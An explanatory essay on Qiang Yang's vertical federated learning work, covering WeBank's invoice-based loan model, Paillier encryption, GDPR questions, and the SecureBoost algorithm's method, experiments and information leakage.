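# Qiang Yang's work on vertical federated learning: SecureBoost and the later survey

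## Why Yang wanted banks to train models with other institutions

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different information about the same people or firms train one machine-learning model together, while each keeps its records on its own computers. For example, a model may predict loan defaults better if it is trained on both a bank's repayment records and a shop's purchase records for the same customers than on either alone. Google proposed federated learning for mobile phones in 2016. Researchers at WeBank, a digital bank founded by the Chinese company Tencent in 2014, extended it to companies, and Qiang Yang, who headed the bank's AI work, publicly argued for it.

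Yang studied astrophysics before computer science and joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2001. HKUST's *Qiang YANG* page lists him as professor emeritus, with transfer learning first among his interests. Transfer learning reuses what a model has learned on one task for another task with few examples. Yang was chief AI officer of WeBank before he moved to Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) in April 2025. PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang* page lists him as its chief AI officer, a half-time chair professor and director of a research institute for federated learning.

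### A table cut by rows or by columns

Yang, in *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*, a set of slides from 2019, illustrated the problem with a retailer and a bank. Put side by side, their records make one table with holes in it:

| Customer | X1 (retailer) | X2 (retailer) | X3 (retailer) | X4 (bank) | X5 (bank) | Y (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 9 | 80 | 600 | 6000 | 600 | No |
| U2 | 4 | 50 | 550 | 5500 | 500 | Yes |
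| U3 | 2 | 35 | 520 | 7200 | 500 | Yes |
| U4 | 10 | 100 | 600 | 6000 | 600 | No |
| U5 | 5 | 75 | 600 | | | |
| U6 | 5 | 75 | 520 | | | |
| U7 | 8 | 80 | 600 | | | |
| U8 | | | | 6000 | 600 | No |
| U9 | | | | 4520 | 500 | Yes |
| U10 | | | | 6000 | 600 | No |

The columns X1 to X5 are features, the facts a model uses to make predictions, such as purchases or an account balance. Y is the label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

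*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) classifies federated learning by how such a table is split between parties. In horizontal federated learning, the table is split by rows, so the parties hold the same features for different people. The paper gives the example of two banks in different regions. Google's phones are another example, since every phone records the same kinds of data about a different user. Each party can train a complete model on its own rows and send only the model changes to a server, which averages them. In vertical federated learning, the table is split by columns, here between X3 and X4. The paper's third class, federated transfer learning, is for parties that share few customers and few features, such as a bank in China and an online shop in the United States.

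Averaging does not work in the vertical case, because the retailer has no labels with which to train a model of default, and the bank's model does not take the retailer's columns as input. Instead, the active party, typically the bank, holds the labels and coordinates the training, while a passive party contributes only features. After training, each party holds only the part of the model for its own columns, so they also have to cooperate on every later prediction. In Yang's slides, the bank sends an encrypted customer ID, the partner looks up the customer and returns a partial score, and the bank adds its own.

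The parties must first find the customers they share, a step called entity alignment, which they usually do by private set intersection. In one common version, each party scrambles its IDs with a secret key and passes them to the other party, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so two doubly scrambled IDs match exactly when the originals do. The retailer and the bank above would learn nothing about the other six customers, but they would learn that they share U1 to U4. The retailer would then know, for example, that U1 uses the bank.

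### Adding numbers that nobody can read

During training the parties exchange intermediate results, values that they compute from their records, such as partial scores and error terms. Sent openly, these could give away a good deal, so the parties encrypt them in a way that still permits arithmetic. Additive homomorphic encryption lets someone add numbers without being able to read them. The scheme in Yang's slides, and later in the SecureBoost algorithm, is Paillier's. It has a public key *n*, with which anyone can encrypt, and a private key, which only the person who decrypts holds. To encrypt a number *m*, one picks a random *r* and computes

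*c* = *r*ⁿ × (1 + *n*)ᵐ, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*².

With *n* = 15, which is far too small for real use but easy to check, *n*² is 225. Encrypting 2 with *r* = 2 gives 158, and encrypting 3 with *r* = 4 gives 154. A party that sees only these two ciphertexts can multiply them to get 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 225. The holder of the private key knows that 15 is 3 × 5 and can use this to work out how to decrypt 32. Raising 32 to the fourth power and dividing by 225 leaves a remainder of 76. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 5. Multiplying by 4 gives 20, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 15, and this is the sum of 2 and 3. Similarly, raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies the encrypted number by the exponent, which is not encrypted, so the square of 158 decrypts to 4.

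Security depends on how hard it is to split *n* into its two prime factors, and real keys are hundreds of digits long. Without the random *r*, the same number would always encrypt to the same ciphertext, and anyone could read a column of yes-or-no labels by encrypting 0 and 1 and comparing the results with the column.

Other tools for the same job include differential privacy and secure multi-party computation. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the presence or absence of any one person barely changes the output, but the noise makes the output somewhat less accurate. Secure multi-party computation is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result from their combined inputs while each learns nothing beyond its own input and that result. These protocols often require a lot of computation.

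### The argument of 2019

In 2019, Yang and colleagues contributed a common framework and an argument about why industry needed it. Little else was new. They cite work from the early 2000s on mining data split by columns, and a 2017 scheme for training a simple vertical model under homomorphic encryption.

Yang and his coauthors began by asking whether AI was due for another downturn. Its recent successes had relied on large amounts of data. They cited AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, which was trained on 300,000 games. Outside a few industries, however, most fields had little data or poor data. The information often existed, but on what they called isolated islands. A seller knows its products and what a customer bought, but not what the customer can afford. Competition, privacy concerns and administrative procedures keep organizations from combining their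 data, and even departments of the same company resist doing so.

Yang and his co-authors argued that the law had made it risky for institutions to pool their data in one place. Usually, one firm collected data, a second cleaned and merged it, and a third built models for others to use. They argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, and China's Cyber Security Law of 2017 both made this practice risky, in part because people could not tell what would happen to their data. The model therefore had to be trained where the data was held. Their formal definition requires only that the federated model's accuracy differ from that of a model trained on pooled data by less than some small amount δ. They made a stronger claim for the vertical method they worked out in detail, which they said is lossless, meaning that it yields the same model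 as pooling would.

This reasoning applies to both horizontal and vertical training, but a bank is likely to find willing partners more easily for vertical training. Two banks in one city hold similar columns of data and compete for the same borrowers, so each has good reason to keep its repayment histories to itself. Yang and his coauthors give the example of a bank and an online shop in the same city. They share most of their customers, but the bank has data on income, spending and credit rating, while the shop has data on browsing and purchases. Neither helps a rival much by cooperating, unless the shop also lends. Competing banks might still cooperate for some purposes. Yang and his coauthors suggest that two banks could compare encrypted customer lists to catch people who borrow from one to repay the other.

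Vertical federated learning adds columns to the training data but loses the rows for customers the parties don't share, a drawback not addressed in the argument. In the table above, each party starts with seven customers, but the joint model can learn from only four. This may hardly matter for a large bank and a national agency. In an interview for DigFin's *What is Federated AI?*, Yang said that user data begin to add value with only 2,000 sources.

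In the same interview he compared data to money: "When you share data, it's like a joint investment." The comparison raises the question of how to divide the returns, which is pressing in vertical training because the bank gets a better loan model, while a partner without labels or a lending business has no direct use for it. Yang and colleagues wrote that all parties in a vertical federation have the same status, but that is true of the protocol at most. To address the imbalance, they proposed an alliance of enterprises that would record how well the joint models performed in use, perhaps on a blockchain, and divide the profits by contribution, so that organisations that provided more data would earn more. They called federated learning a business model as well as a technical standard. They did not settle how to calculate the shares. In slides from the same year, Yang posed this as a research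 question: given a limited budget at each moment, how much should each data owner receive?

### The invoice agency and the bank

*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, describes FedRiskCtrl, a model that WeBank deployed to judge the risk of loans to small and micro enterprises. WeBank, the active party, held credit features and the labels, while an invoice agency, the passive party, held features drawn from firms' invoices. Invoices show how much business a firm really does, which a lender to small firms would like to know but often cannot see.

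The two parties first used private set intersection to find the firms they both served. They then trained the model on FATE, an open-source platform that WeBank had started. The article outlines the training in the same four steps as the 2019 paper. The steps are easiest to follow for linear regression, the paper's example, in which a firm's score is a weighted sum of its features.

1. A coordinator creates the encryption keys and gives the public key to the agency and the bank. It keeps the private key.
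2. For each shared firm the agency computes its part of the score, encrypts it and sends it to the bank. Suppose that part is 0.2, the bank's own part is 0.5, and the firm defaulted, which the label records as 1. The error is 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.3. The bank obtains it only in encrypted form, by adding its own −0.5 under encryption, and returns the result.
3. The agency multiplies each encrypted error by its own feature for that firm and adds up the products over all firms. The sum is its gradient, which tells it in which direction and how far to shift each weight. It adds a random number as a mask and sends the total to the coordinator. The bank does the same for its own features.
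4. The coordinator decrypts the masked totals and sends them back. Each party subtracts its mask and adjusts its weights, and the next round begins.

The bank does not share its labels or balances with the agency, or see the agency's invoices. The agency sees only one unencrypted total per feature, summed over a great many firms, and Yang and colleagues argue that these totals give too few equations to solve for so many unknowns. Their guarantee assumes semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. It also assumes a coordinator that colludes with neither side, and they suggested a government authority or a secure computing node. The 2020 article adds that the coordinator may sit inside one of the two parties, which is a weaker arrangement. It does not identify the coordinator that WeBank used.

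The article states that the joint model performed "significantly better" than a model built on the bank's data alone, but it gives no figures. It also states that the joint model should do as well as one trained on pooled data, which is an expectation rather than a measurement. Chen Tianjian, deputy general manager of WeBank's AI department and a co-author of the 2019 paper, said in DigFin's *Tencent's WeBank applying "federated learning" in A.I* that the model had halved the number of defaults among the bank's loans to these customers.

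That would be a large effect, but it is hard to interpret. The number of defaults falls when a bank picks better borrowers, but also when it rejects more applicants. Chen did not give the number of loans or the default rate before and after, or a comparison with similar firms assessed by the old model over the same months. The first model dated from April and the interview apparently from later that year, so few loans can have had time to go bad. Even a well-measured halving could not be attributed to federated learning itself. If the method is lossless, training on pooled data would have given the same improvement, so the invoice data would account for it.

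The case does support the claim that institutions will take part if they keep control of their data. Chen said invoice centres agreed to work with WeBank because they would remain the only owners and controllers of their data. This also comes from an interested party, but a national invoice centre did take part, and the bank apparently learned something new from its data. According to DigFin, the model took up to four months to become useful and normally needs an update only every six months, so slow encrypted computation did little harm here.

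### Whether keeping records in place satisfies the law

The legal part of Yang's argument is weaker than the commercial part. Yang states in his slides that the law bars the parties from exchanging raw data, but European law is more permissive. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data and pass them on if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. The GDPR also applies when no records are exchanged, because matching customers, computing scores from their data and training a model all count as processing, wherever the computer is. The 2019 paper's complaint that people cannot tell what will happen to their data applies equally to someone whose bank trains a model with a shop without telling them.

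FedRiskCtrl is an awkward test case for the GDPR, because WeBank lends in China and the rows in its table are firms, while the GDPR protects natural persons. The distinction between firms and people is less clear for a sole trader, and it doesn't arise in the bank-and-shop example Yang used to explain the method, because the rows there are people.

The legal position then depends on whether the exchanged values are themselves personal data. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) at first thought they were not. In *Federated Learning* (2023), a blog post about the vertical kind, it concluded that nobody could re-identify the people concerned, because each party turns its records into a new representation before sending anything. Its innovation division later wrote a more cautious report with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In it, the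 two bodies warned against assuming that exchanged data or the finished model are anonymous (EDPS, 2025). The organisation responsible has to assess, case by case, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the parties exchange. Local training still needs a valid legal basis, transparency and security. The report is not a statement of EDPS policy, and the two bodies acknowledged in it that reconstructing training data from such values is difficult and in most cases may be impossible.

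Most of its analysis concerns horizontal training, where phones or hospitals send updates that blend many records. Individual records are more exposed in vertical training, because the parties exchange values row by row for customers they have just matched.

A court ruling from September 2025 partly supports the opposite view. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the case, in which an EU body had sent a third party pseudonymised data, with codes in place of names. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court accepted that such data can be non-personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The sender must still tell people about the recipient, even if the recipient cannot identify them. The judgment interpreted the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU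 Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines the terms identically.

The ruling helps a vertical federation less than it first seems to. After entity alignment, both parties know which customer each row describes, so neither can argue that the names are missing. They would have to argue that they can't read the values, which is plausible for a party that holds ciphertexts without the key, but much less so for anyone who sees decrypted results.

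The rule may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data, and in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities objected that this went "far beyond" a technical adjustment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies urged to reject commission's GDPR change* (2026). Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, described a September compromise draft from EU governments under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. In October, member states agreed on a position that keeps the general definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

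Federated learning can be defended without relying on any of this. Bürgler (2025), in *Federated Learning*, concedes that local training falls under the GDPR and that updates may be personal data, but argues that the company has less to justify. It shares only what the training requires, which serves data minimisation, and it creates no central store for attackers to target. Both count in the company's favour when a regulator weighs its interests against those of its customers, or asks whether the new use of the data is compatible with the purpose for which the company collected them. The EDPS lists much the same advantages. This is a sound argument for preferring federated training to pooling, but it is a weaker claim than the one in Yang's slides, because the regulator can still decide against the company.

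Bürgler also points out that federated learning makes it harder to honour people's right to have their data erased. Removing one person's influence from a trained model usually requires access to the training data, which no single party in a federation has. Researchers have focused instead on removing a whole participant's influence. That works when each participant is one person's phone, but in a vertical federation the participants are institutions such as a bank and an invoice agency, and the person requesting erasure has only one row in each institution's table.

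## How SecureBoost builds one model from separate data

The linear model with which Yang and colleagues explained vertical training gives every feature a fixed weight, so it cannot express, for example, that a low bank balance is a warning sign only in a firm that issues few invoices. Decision trees can express such conditions, and programs that combine many trees do very well on tables of customer data. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report in *XGBoost* that 17 of the 29 winning entries described on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015 used one such program, their own XGBoost. SecureBoost is a version of the same method for data split by columns. Cheng, Fan and colleagues, with Yang as the last of six authors, introduced it in *SecureBoost* (2019) and published the final version in the journal IEEE Intelligent Systems in 2021.

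### Trees that correct one another

A decision tree sorts customers by a series of tests, such as whether a balance is below 5,000. Each customer ends up at one of the tree's leaves, and each leaf has a number called its weight. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. A customer's score is the sum of the weights of the leaves they reach, one per tree.

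For a yes-or-no label such as default, the program converts a score *s* into a probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. A loss function measures how far the probabilities are from what happened. For each customer the program needs two numbers: *g*, the first derivative of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the score rises, and *h*, the second derivative, which is the rate at which that slope changes. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels they are

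*g* = *p* − *y* and *h* = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *y* is 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who did not.

XGBoost uses *g* and *h* to approximate each customer's loss by a parabola. Suppose a leaf holds customers whose *g* values add up to *G* and whose *h* values add up to *H*. Giving the leaf a weight *w* then changes the loss by about *Gw* + ½(*H* + λ)*w*², where λ is a setting that discourages large weights. The lowest point of this curve is at

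*w* = −*G* / (*H* + λ),

and there the loss has fallen by ½ *G*² / (*H* + λ). A split replaces one leaf with two, so its gain is the fall in loss with two leaves minus the fall with one:

gain = ½ [ *G*ₗ² / (*H*ₗ + λ) + *G*ᵣ² / (*H*ᵣ + λ) − *G*² / (*H* + λ) ] − γ.

The letters l and r stand for the left and right leaves, and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. The program computes the gain for many possible splits, chooses the one with the largest gain, and repeats the search on each side until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

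Take four borrowers, two of whom defaulted. An invoice agency knows how many invoices each one issues per month, and a bank knows who has a savings account:

| Borrower | Defaulted (*y*) | *g* | *h* | Invoices (agency) | Savings account (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 12 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 18 | No |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 45 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60 | No |

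Every prediction starts at 0.5, with λ = 1 and γ = 0. Splitting at 30 invoices puts A and B on the left, where *G* is −1 and *H* is 0.5, and C and D on the right, where *G* is 1 and *H* is 0.5. Each side contributes 1 / 1.5 = 0.667, and the undivided group contributes 0 because its *g* values sum to 0. The gain is half of 1.333, or 0.667. The leaf weights are 0.667 for A and B and −0.667 for C and D. Splitting on the savings account puts one defaulter on each side, so *G* is 0 on both sides and the gain is 0.

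Programs usually add only a fraction of each leaf's weight to the score, so that no single tree dominates. Cheng and colleagues used a fraction of 0.3 in their experiments. With that fraction, A's score rises from 0 to 0.2, and A's predicted probability of default rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The *g* for A is now −0.45, and the second tree starts from that smaller error.

### Finding a split without showing the labels

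Cheng and colleagues built their protocol on two observations about these formulas. First, the gain and the leaf weights depend only on sums of *g* and *h*, so the agency can evaluate thresholds on its invoice counts without the labels if it can add up *g* and *h* for the borrowers on each side. Second, the bank cannot simply send the agency each borrower's *g* and *h*, because *g* would reveal the labels. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, *g* is negative for everyone who defaulted and positive for everyone else.

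Additive homomorphic encryption resolves the conflict. Before training, the parties align their customer lists, and the bank, as the active party, creates a Paillier key pair and keeps the private key.

1. At the start of each tree, the bank computes *g* and *h* for every shared customer, encrypts them one by one and sends them to the agency.
2. The agency sorts its customers into bins for each of its features, for example the tenth of firms with the fewest invoices, then the next tenth. For each bin it adds up the encrypted *g* values and the encrypted *h* values, neither of which it can read.
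3. The agency sends these totals to the bank, which decrypts them. By adding up the bins from the lowest upwards, the bank gets *G* and *H* for the left side of every possible threshold, and it subtracts them from the overall totals to get the right side. It calculates the gain of each split and compares them with the best split on its own features.
4. If one of the agency's splits wins, the bank sends back the number of the feature and the number of the bin. The agency looks up the threshold they stand for and stores it in its own lookup table. It returns the number of that record and a list of the customers who go left.
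5. The bank marks this point in the tree with the agency's ID and the record number, divides the customers accordingly, and searches for the next split on each side. At the leaves it calculates the weights and keeps them.

In the example, the agency would return encrypted totals for the bin below 30 invoices, and the bank would decrypt them to −1 and 0.5. The bank would learn that a split on one of the agency's features is worth 0.667 and which borrowers fall on each side, but it would not learn that the threshold is 30. According to FATE's *Hetero SecureBoost*, the open-source version's documentation, the agency also replaces the feature and threshold with a code, so the bank picks a code without knowing what it stands for.

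Paillier encryption works on whole numbers, but *g* and *h* are fractions. SecureBoost therefore multiplies each value by 2⁵³ and drops the remaining fraction before encrypting, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain in *SecureBoost+*. The toy key *n* = 15 from the previous section is large enough to illustrate this with a factor of 4. A *g* of −0.5 becomes −2, which is stored as 13 because the system counts in remainders of 15. Two of these add up to 26, which leaves a remainder of 11. The bank reads remainders in the upper half of the range as negative, so 11 means −4, and dividing by 4 gives the correct total of −1.

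The bins keep the traffic manageable. If the agency offered every customer's value as a possible threshold, 30,000 customers and 10 features would require 600,000 encrypted totals for the first split. With 1,000 customers per bin, 600 are enough. Each total takes up 128 bytes at the key length Cheng and colleagues used, so the bins reduce the traffic from about 77 megabytes to about 77 kilobytes.

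Unlike the linear method, SecureBoost needs no coordinator. The bank can hold the private key because it encrypts its own information, and the agency replies with totals over many customers. Those totals, and the lists of customers sent to the left branch, still reveal some information. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned about the groups of customers at the leaves.

### Predicting for a new customer

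After training, the bank knows every tree's shape and leaf weights, and each party knows the thresholds for its own features. Cheng and colleagues illustrate prediction with an example in which three parties predict whether a new customer, X6, will pay on time. Party 1, the active party, holds data on monthly bill payments and education. Party 2 holds age, gender and marital status, and party 3 holds the amount of credit the customer has received.

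The first point in the tree is marked "party 1, record 1". Party 1 finds this record in its lookup table, which gives the feature as bill payment and the threshold as 5,000. X6's bill is 4,367, so X6 goes left. The next point is marked "party 3, record 1", so party 1 asks party 3 to apply that record to X6. Party 3 compares X6's credit with the threshold, which Cheng and colleagues give as 800 in slides for a 2019 workshop, and replies only "left" or "right". Party 1 then reads the weight of the leaf and adds the weights from all the trees to get the score. If the bill had been above 5,000, party 2 would have run the next test, which checks whether the customer is under 40.

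To score a customer with SecureBoost, a partner has to answer a separate request at every point in every tree where one of its features decides the path, whereas in a linear model it returns one partial score per customer. A lender that uses SecureBoost for live loan applications therefore depends on its partners' computers being available and quick.

### Why the result matches pooled training

Cheng and colleagues prove that SecureBoost is lossless by comparing it with a program that trains on the pooled table. If both start from the same prediction for every customer, they begin with the same *g* and *h*. Encryption does not change the sums, so both calculate the same gain for each possible split and choose the same split. They therefore divide the customers into the same groups, and the same argument applies to each later split until the first tree is complete. Both trees have the same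 leaf weights, so both programs start the second tree with the same predictions and the same *g* and *h*. The same holds for every later tree.

The theorem requires the same initialisation and parameters, and its proof also depends on the same candidate splits. XGBoost's approximate search, as Chen and Guestrin describe it, spaces its thresholds so that each bin holds a similar share of the total *h* rather than a similar number of customers, which gives more weight to customers about whom the model is still unsure. An agency that sees *h* only in encrypted form cannot space its thresholds this way. In the first tree every customer has the same *h*, so XGBoost's method and ordinary percentiles give the same thresholds, but after that the thresholds can differ, and so can the trees. SecureBoost is therefore lossless compared with a pooled program that uses the same bins and, where each tree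 uses a random sample of customers, the same samples.

The rounding matters little, since a factor of 2⁵³ preserves nearly 16 decimal places. A more important limitation is that the theorem covers only the customers the parties share, so a bank's own model, trained on all its customers, could still outperform the joint model.

### Approximation and noise in other methods

Cheng and colleagues presented exactness as SecureBoost's main advantage over earlier work. Trees for data split by columns already existed, but by their account these handled only discrete values, such as categories, and revealed how the labels were distributed. They also pointed out that an earlier method for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, only approximates the loss. That method, described by Hardy, Henecka and colleagues in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity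 resolution* (2017), replaces the exact loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with log 2 − *z*/2 + *z*²/8, because additive encryption cannot evaluate the exact function. Here *z* is the score if the label is positive and minus the score if it is negative. At *z* = 1 the two are almost equal, at 0.313 and 0.318. At *z* = 5, a confident and correct prediction, the exact loss is 0.007 but the approximation is 1.32, higher than the 0.69 for a fifty-fifty prediction.

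XGBoost also approximates the loss by a parabola, but it calculates a new one for each customer, around the current score, every time it adds a tree. SecureBoost can do the same because only the additions take place under encryption. The bank calculates *g* and *h* unencrypted, from labels and scores it already has, and does the squaring and dividing after decrypting the sums.

In practice, the approximation may reduce accuracy only slightly. Hardy and colleagues reported that their system was as accurate as one that pooled the data, and that putting the features on a common scale was enough for good performance. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the method will "inevitably cause a loss of accuracy", which is true of the mathematics, but those tests did not show a loss.

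Their objection that noise can greatly reduce a model's performance also looks too strong for credit data. In *FederBoost*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had the passive parties tell the active party which bin each customer falls into, after randomly moving about 22% of customers to a wrong bin. The active party then trained the trees alone, without encryption. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The noise lowered the AUC from 0.859 to 0.857 on one credit dataset and from 0.777 to 0.773 on another. But the active party receives a noisy version of every feature for every customer, whereas in SecureBoost it receives only totals and the outcomes of the splits it selects.

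### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested SecureBoost on the same two public credit datasets. The first has 150,000 people and 10 attributes and is used to predict serious financial trouble. The second has 30,000 people and is used to predict whether they will pay on time. Cheng and colleagues report 25 attributes for the second dataset and Tian and colleagues report 23, probably because the file's 25 columns include an ID and the label. Cheng and colleagues split the columns in half to simulate two parties, trained on two thirds of the rows and tested on the rest. Each tree had a maximum depth of 3 and used 80% of the training rows.

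On the training data, SecureBoost's loss fell along a similar curve to that of XGBoost and another standard program that had all the columns. On the test data it did slightly better than both. The theorem that SecureBoost is lossless implies it should do exactly as well, so the difference suggests that the programs differed in some detail, such as their bins or random samples. The final AUC was 0.846 on the first dataset and 0.770 on the second, up from 0.700 and 0.638 after a single tree. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, was 93% and 82%, but it is less informative because most people pay. On the second dataset, the first tree identified no defaulters correctly and was still right 78% of the time.

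Tian and colleagues ran XGBoost on the pooled columns of both datasets and got 0.861 and 0.780. The gap of 0.01 to 0.015 does not refute the theorem, because the two teams trained on different random samples and did not necessarily use the same settings. Chen and colleagues later made a closer comparison on larger datasets, with 25 trees of depth 5 and up to 32 bins per feature for both programs:

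| Dataset | Examples | Features | XGBoost, pooled (AUC) | SecureBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give credit | 150,000 | 10 | 0.872 | 0.874 |
| Susy (physics) | 5,000,000 | 18 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Higgs (physics) | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0.808 | 0.806 |
| Epsilon | 400,000 | 2,000 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

These scores show that SecureBoost fits the training data about as well as XGBoost does, although the models are evidently not identical. Because the scores were calculated on the training data, they do not measure how well either model would do on new cases.

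The running times are harder to apply to a real bank. Aligning two lists of 1,000 customers took under a second, and aligning lists of a million took 17 minutes. Training time on the second credit dataset grew almost in proportion to the depth of the trees, and the numbers of customers and features affected it about equally. This would be expected if encrypted addition takes up most of the training time. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a tree of depth 3 with 20,000 customers, 12 partner features and 32 bins requires about 1.4 million encrypted additions, 40,000 encryptions and about 6,000 decryptions. Hardy and colleagues estimate that one encrypted addition takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

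Cheng and colleagues ran these experiments on a single machine with a laptop processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, so the timings include no network delay. They used 512-bit keys. Researchers factored a number of that length in 1999, and Chen and colleagues give 1,024 or 2,048 bits as usual for SecureBoost. Longer keys slow every encrypted operation, so the original timings show how running time grows but understate how long SecureBoost would take in practice.

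All these comparisons are with pooled training. Cheng and colleagues did not test how much better the joint model is than one trained only on the active party's columns, which a bank would want to know before approaching an invoice agency. The theorem does not show that the partner's data improves the model, because it would hold even if that data were worthless. The closest evidence comes from a variant designed to leak less, in which the active party builds the first tree alone. That tree's AUC was 0.691 on the first dataset and 0.632 on the second, so building it jointly added less than 0.01 in each case. But a tree of depth 3 has at most seven splits, and the partner's columns could add more over a full sequence of trees.

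## What SecureBoost reveals, and how later versions changed it

SecureBoost leaks some information. The bank learns from the totals it decrypts, and both sides learn from the lists of customers at each split. Cheng and colleagues write in the paper's security section that "there is some leakage", although they claim in the abstract that the method "reveals no information of each private data provider".

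### What each side learns

The bank learns more than the agency. At every split, it sees which customers go left or right and which party's feature decides the split. It also decrypts *G* and *H* for every bin of every partner feature, including features that the model never uses. These totals are easy to interpret in the first tree, where every prediction starts at 0.5. Each customer has an *h* of 0.25, so an *H* of 250 means that the bin holds 1,000 customers. Each defaulter adds −0.5 to *G* and everyone else adds 0.5, so a *G* of 350 means that 150 of the 1,000 defaulted. The bank can therefore work out the default rate for each bin, although it does not know what the feature is or where the bins begin and end.

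Cheng and colleagues point out that the parties could use secure multi-party computation to compare the splits while the totals stay encrypted. The bank would then see only the totals for each party's best split, but training would be much slower. They thought the parties could keep the bank from learning who goes left and who goes right only by accepting far slower predictions.

The agency cannot read any totals, but it knows which customers its own splits put together. Since the splits are chosen to separate defaulters from everyone else, customers at the same leaf probably have the same label. How probable this is depends on leaf purity, the share of a leaf's training examples that belong to its majority class. Cheng and colleagues prove that anyone who knows a first-tree leaf's weight *w* and the starting prediction *a* can work out the share of positive examples:

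θ = *a* + *a*(1 − *a*)*w*.

With a starting prediction of 0.5 and a weight of 1.2, θ is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2, or 80%. This matches a direct count. If 80 of 100 customers at a leaf defaulted, *G* is −30 and *H* is 25, so the weight is 30 / 25, or 1.2. The formula leaves out λ, which matters mainly for small leaves. Borrowers A and B in the earlier example both defaulted, but their leaf's weight of 0.667 gives a θ of only 67%.

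### Letting the bank build the first tree alone

The bank can keep the leaf weights to itself, but the agency still sees the groups. Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed Reduced-Leakage SecureBoost, or RL-SecureBoost, in which the bank builds the first tree from its own features and the partners join from the second tree onwards. Because later trees fit only the remaining errors, their leaves should say less about the labels. The results on the two credit datasets were:

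| Dataset | Mean purity, first tree | Mean purity, second tree | AUC, SecureBoost | AUC, RL-SecureBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit 1 (150,000 people) | 0.806 | 0.667 | 0.846 | 0.842 |
| Credit 2 (30,000 people) | 0.716 | 0.638 | 0.770 | 0.768 |

The drop in accuracy is clearly small. Cheng and colleagues write that RL-SecureBoost is still lossless because a statistical test found no significant difference. This is a weaker sense of "lossless" than in their theorem, since a program with all the columns could choose a different first tree.

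The evidence on privacy is much less convincing. Cheng and colleagues call a second-tree purity of just over 0.6 "good enough to ensure a safe protocol", but they do not say what level would be unsafe or why.

The SecureBoost paper also offers a proof that partners can learn less when the first tree is purer. The proof relies on several approximations and assumes equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is far from true of loan defaults. The argument is that a purer first tree makes the average error for positive examples differ more from the average error for negative ones, and that this difference mixes the labels in later leaves. But the proof moves an absolute value inside a sum, which yields only an upper limit on the difference. Suppose a first tree has two leaves of 100 customers each, one with 80 defaulters and the other with 20. By symmetry, the average error is the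 same for defaulters and non-defaulters. If the leaves instead held 95 and 5 defaulters, the tree would be purer, but the difference would still be zero.

The purity figures are puzzling. If 93 of every 100 customers pay, mean purity cannot be below 0.93 however a tree divides them, because the majority at each leaf is at least as large as the number of payers there. On the first dataset, the first tree was right 93% of the time while finding almost none of the people in financial trouble. On the second, the first tree was right 78% of the time without finding any defaulters, so at least 78% of the test customers must have paid. All four purity figures are below these shares. Cheng and colleagues may have measured purity on a sample with more equal classes, which would also suit their proof, but they do not mention rebalancing. If they did rebalance, guessing would give a purity of 0.5, and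 a purity of 0.638 would still give a partner some information.

### What later attacks recovered

Researchers have since tried to recover both the agency's features and the bank's labels. In *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware*, Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020) studied a bank that follows the protocol but tries to learn about the agency's data. Papadopoulos was also a co-author of SecureBoost. The bank compares the decrypted totals with the individual *g* values, which it calculated itself, to estimate the order of the customers on each of the agency's features, for example who issues more invoices than whom. In their illustration with three customers, a single split is enough to identify the customer with the lowest value. Large bins make this harder, since many groups of customers could produce about the same total.

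Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, got further by assuming a less honest bank, which slightly alters the numbers it encrypts so that the totals it gets back carry extra information about who is in each bin. In tests on FATE, they recovered this partial order with 100% accuracy when the parties trained a single tree. They call the attacker semi-honest because the messages keep their usual form and the model is no less accurate. This stretches the term, since a party that sends altered values is not really following the protocol. The agency sees only ciphertexts, so it cannot detect the change.

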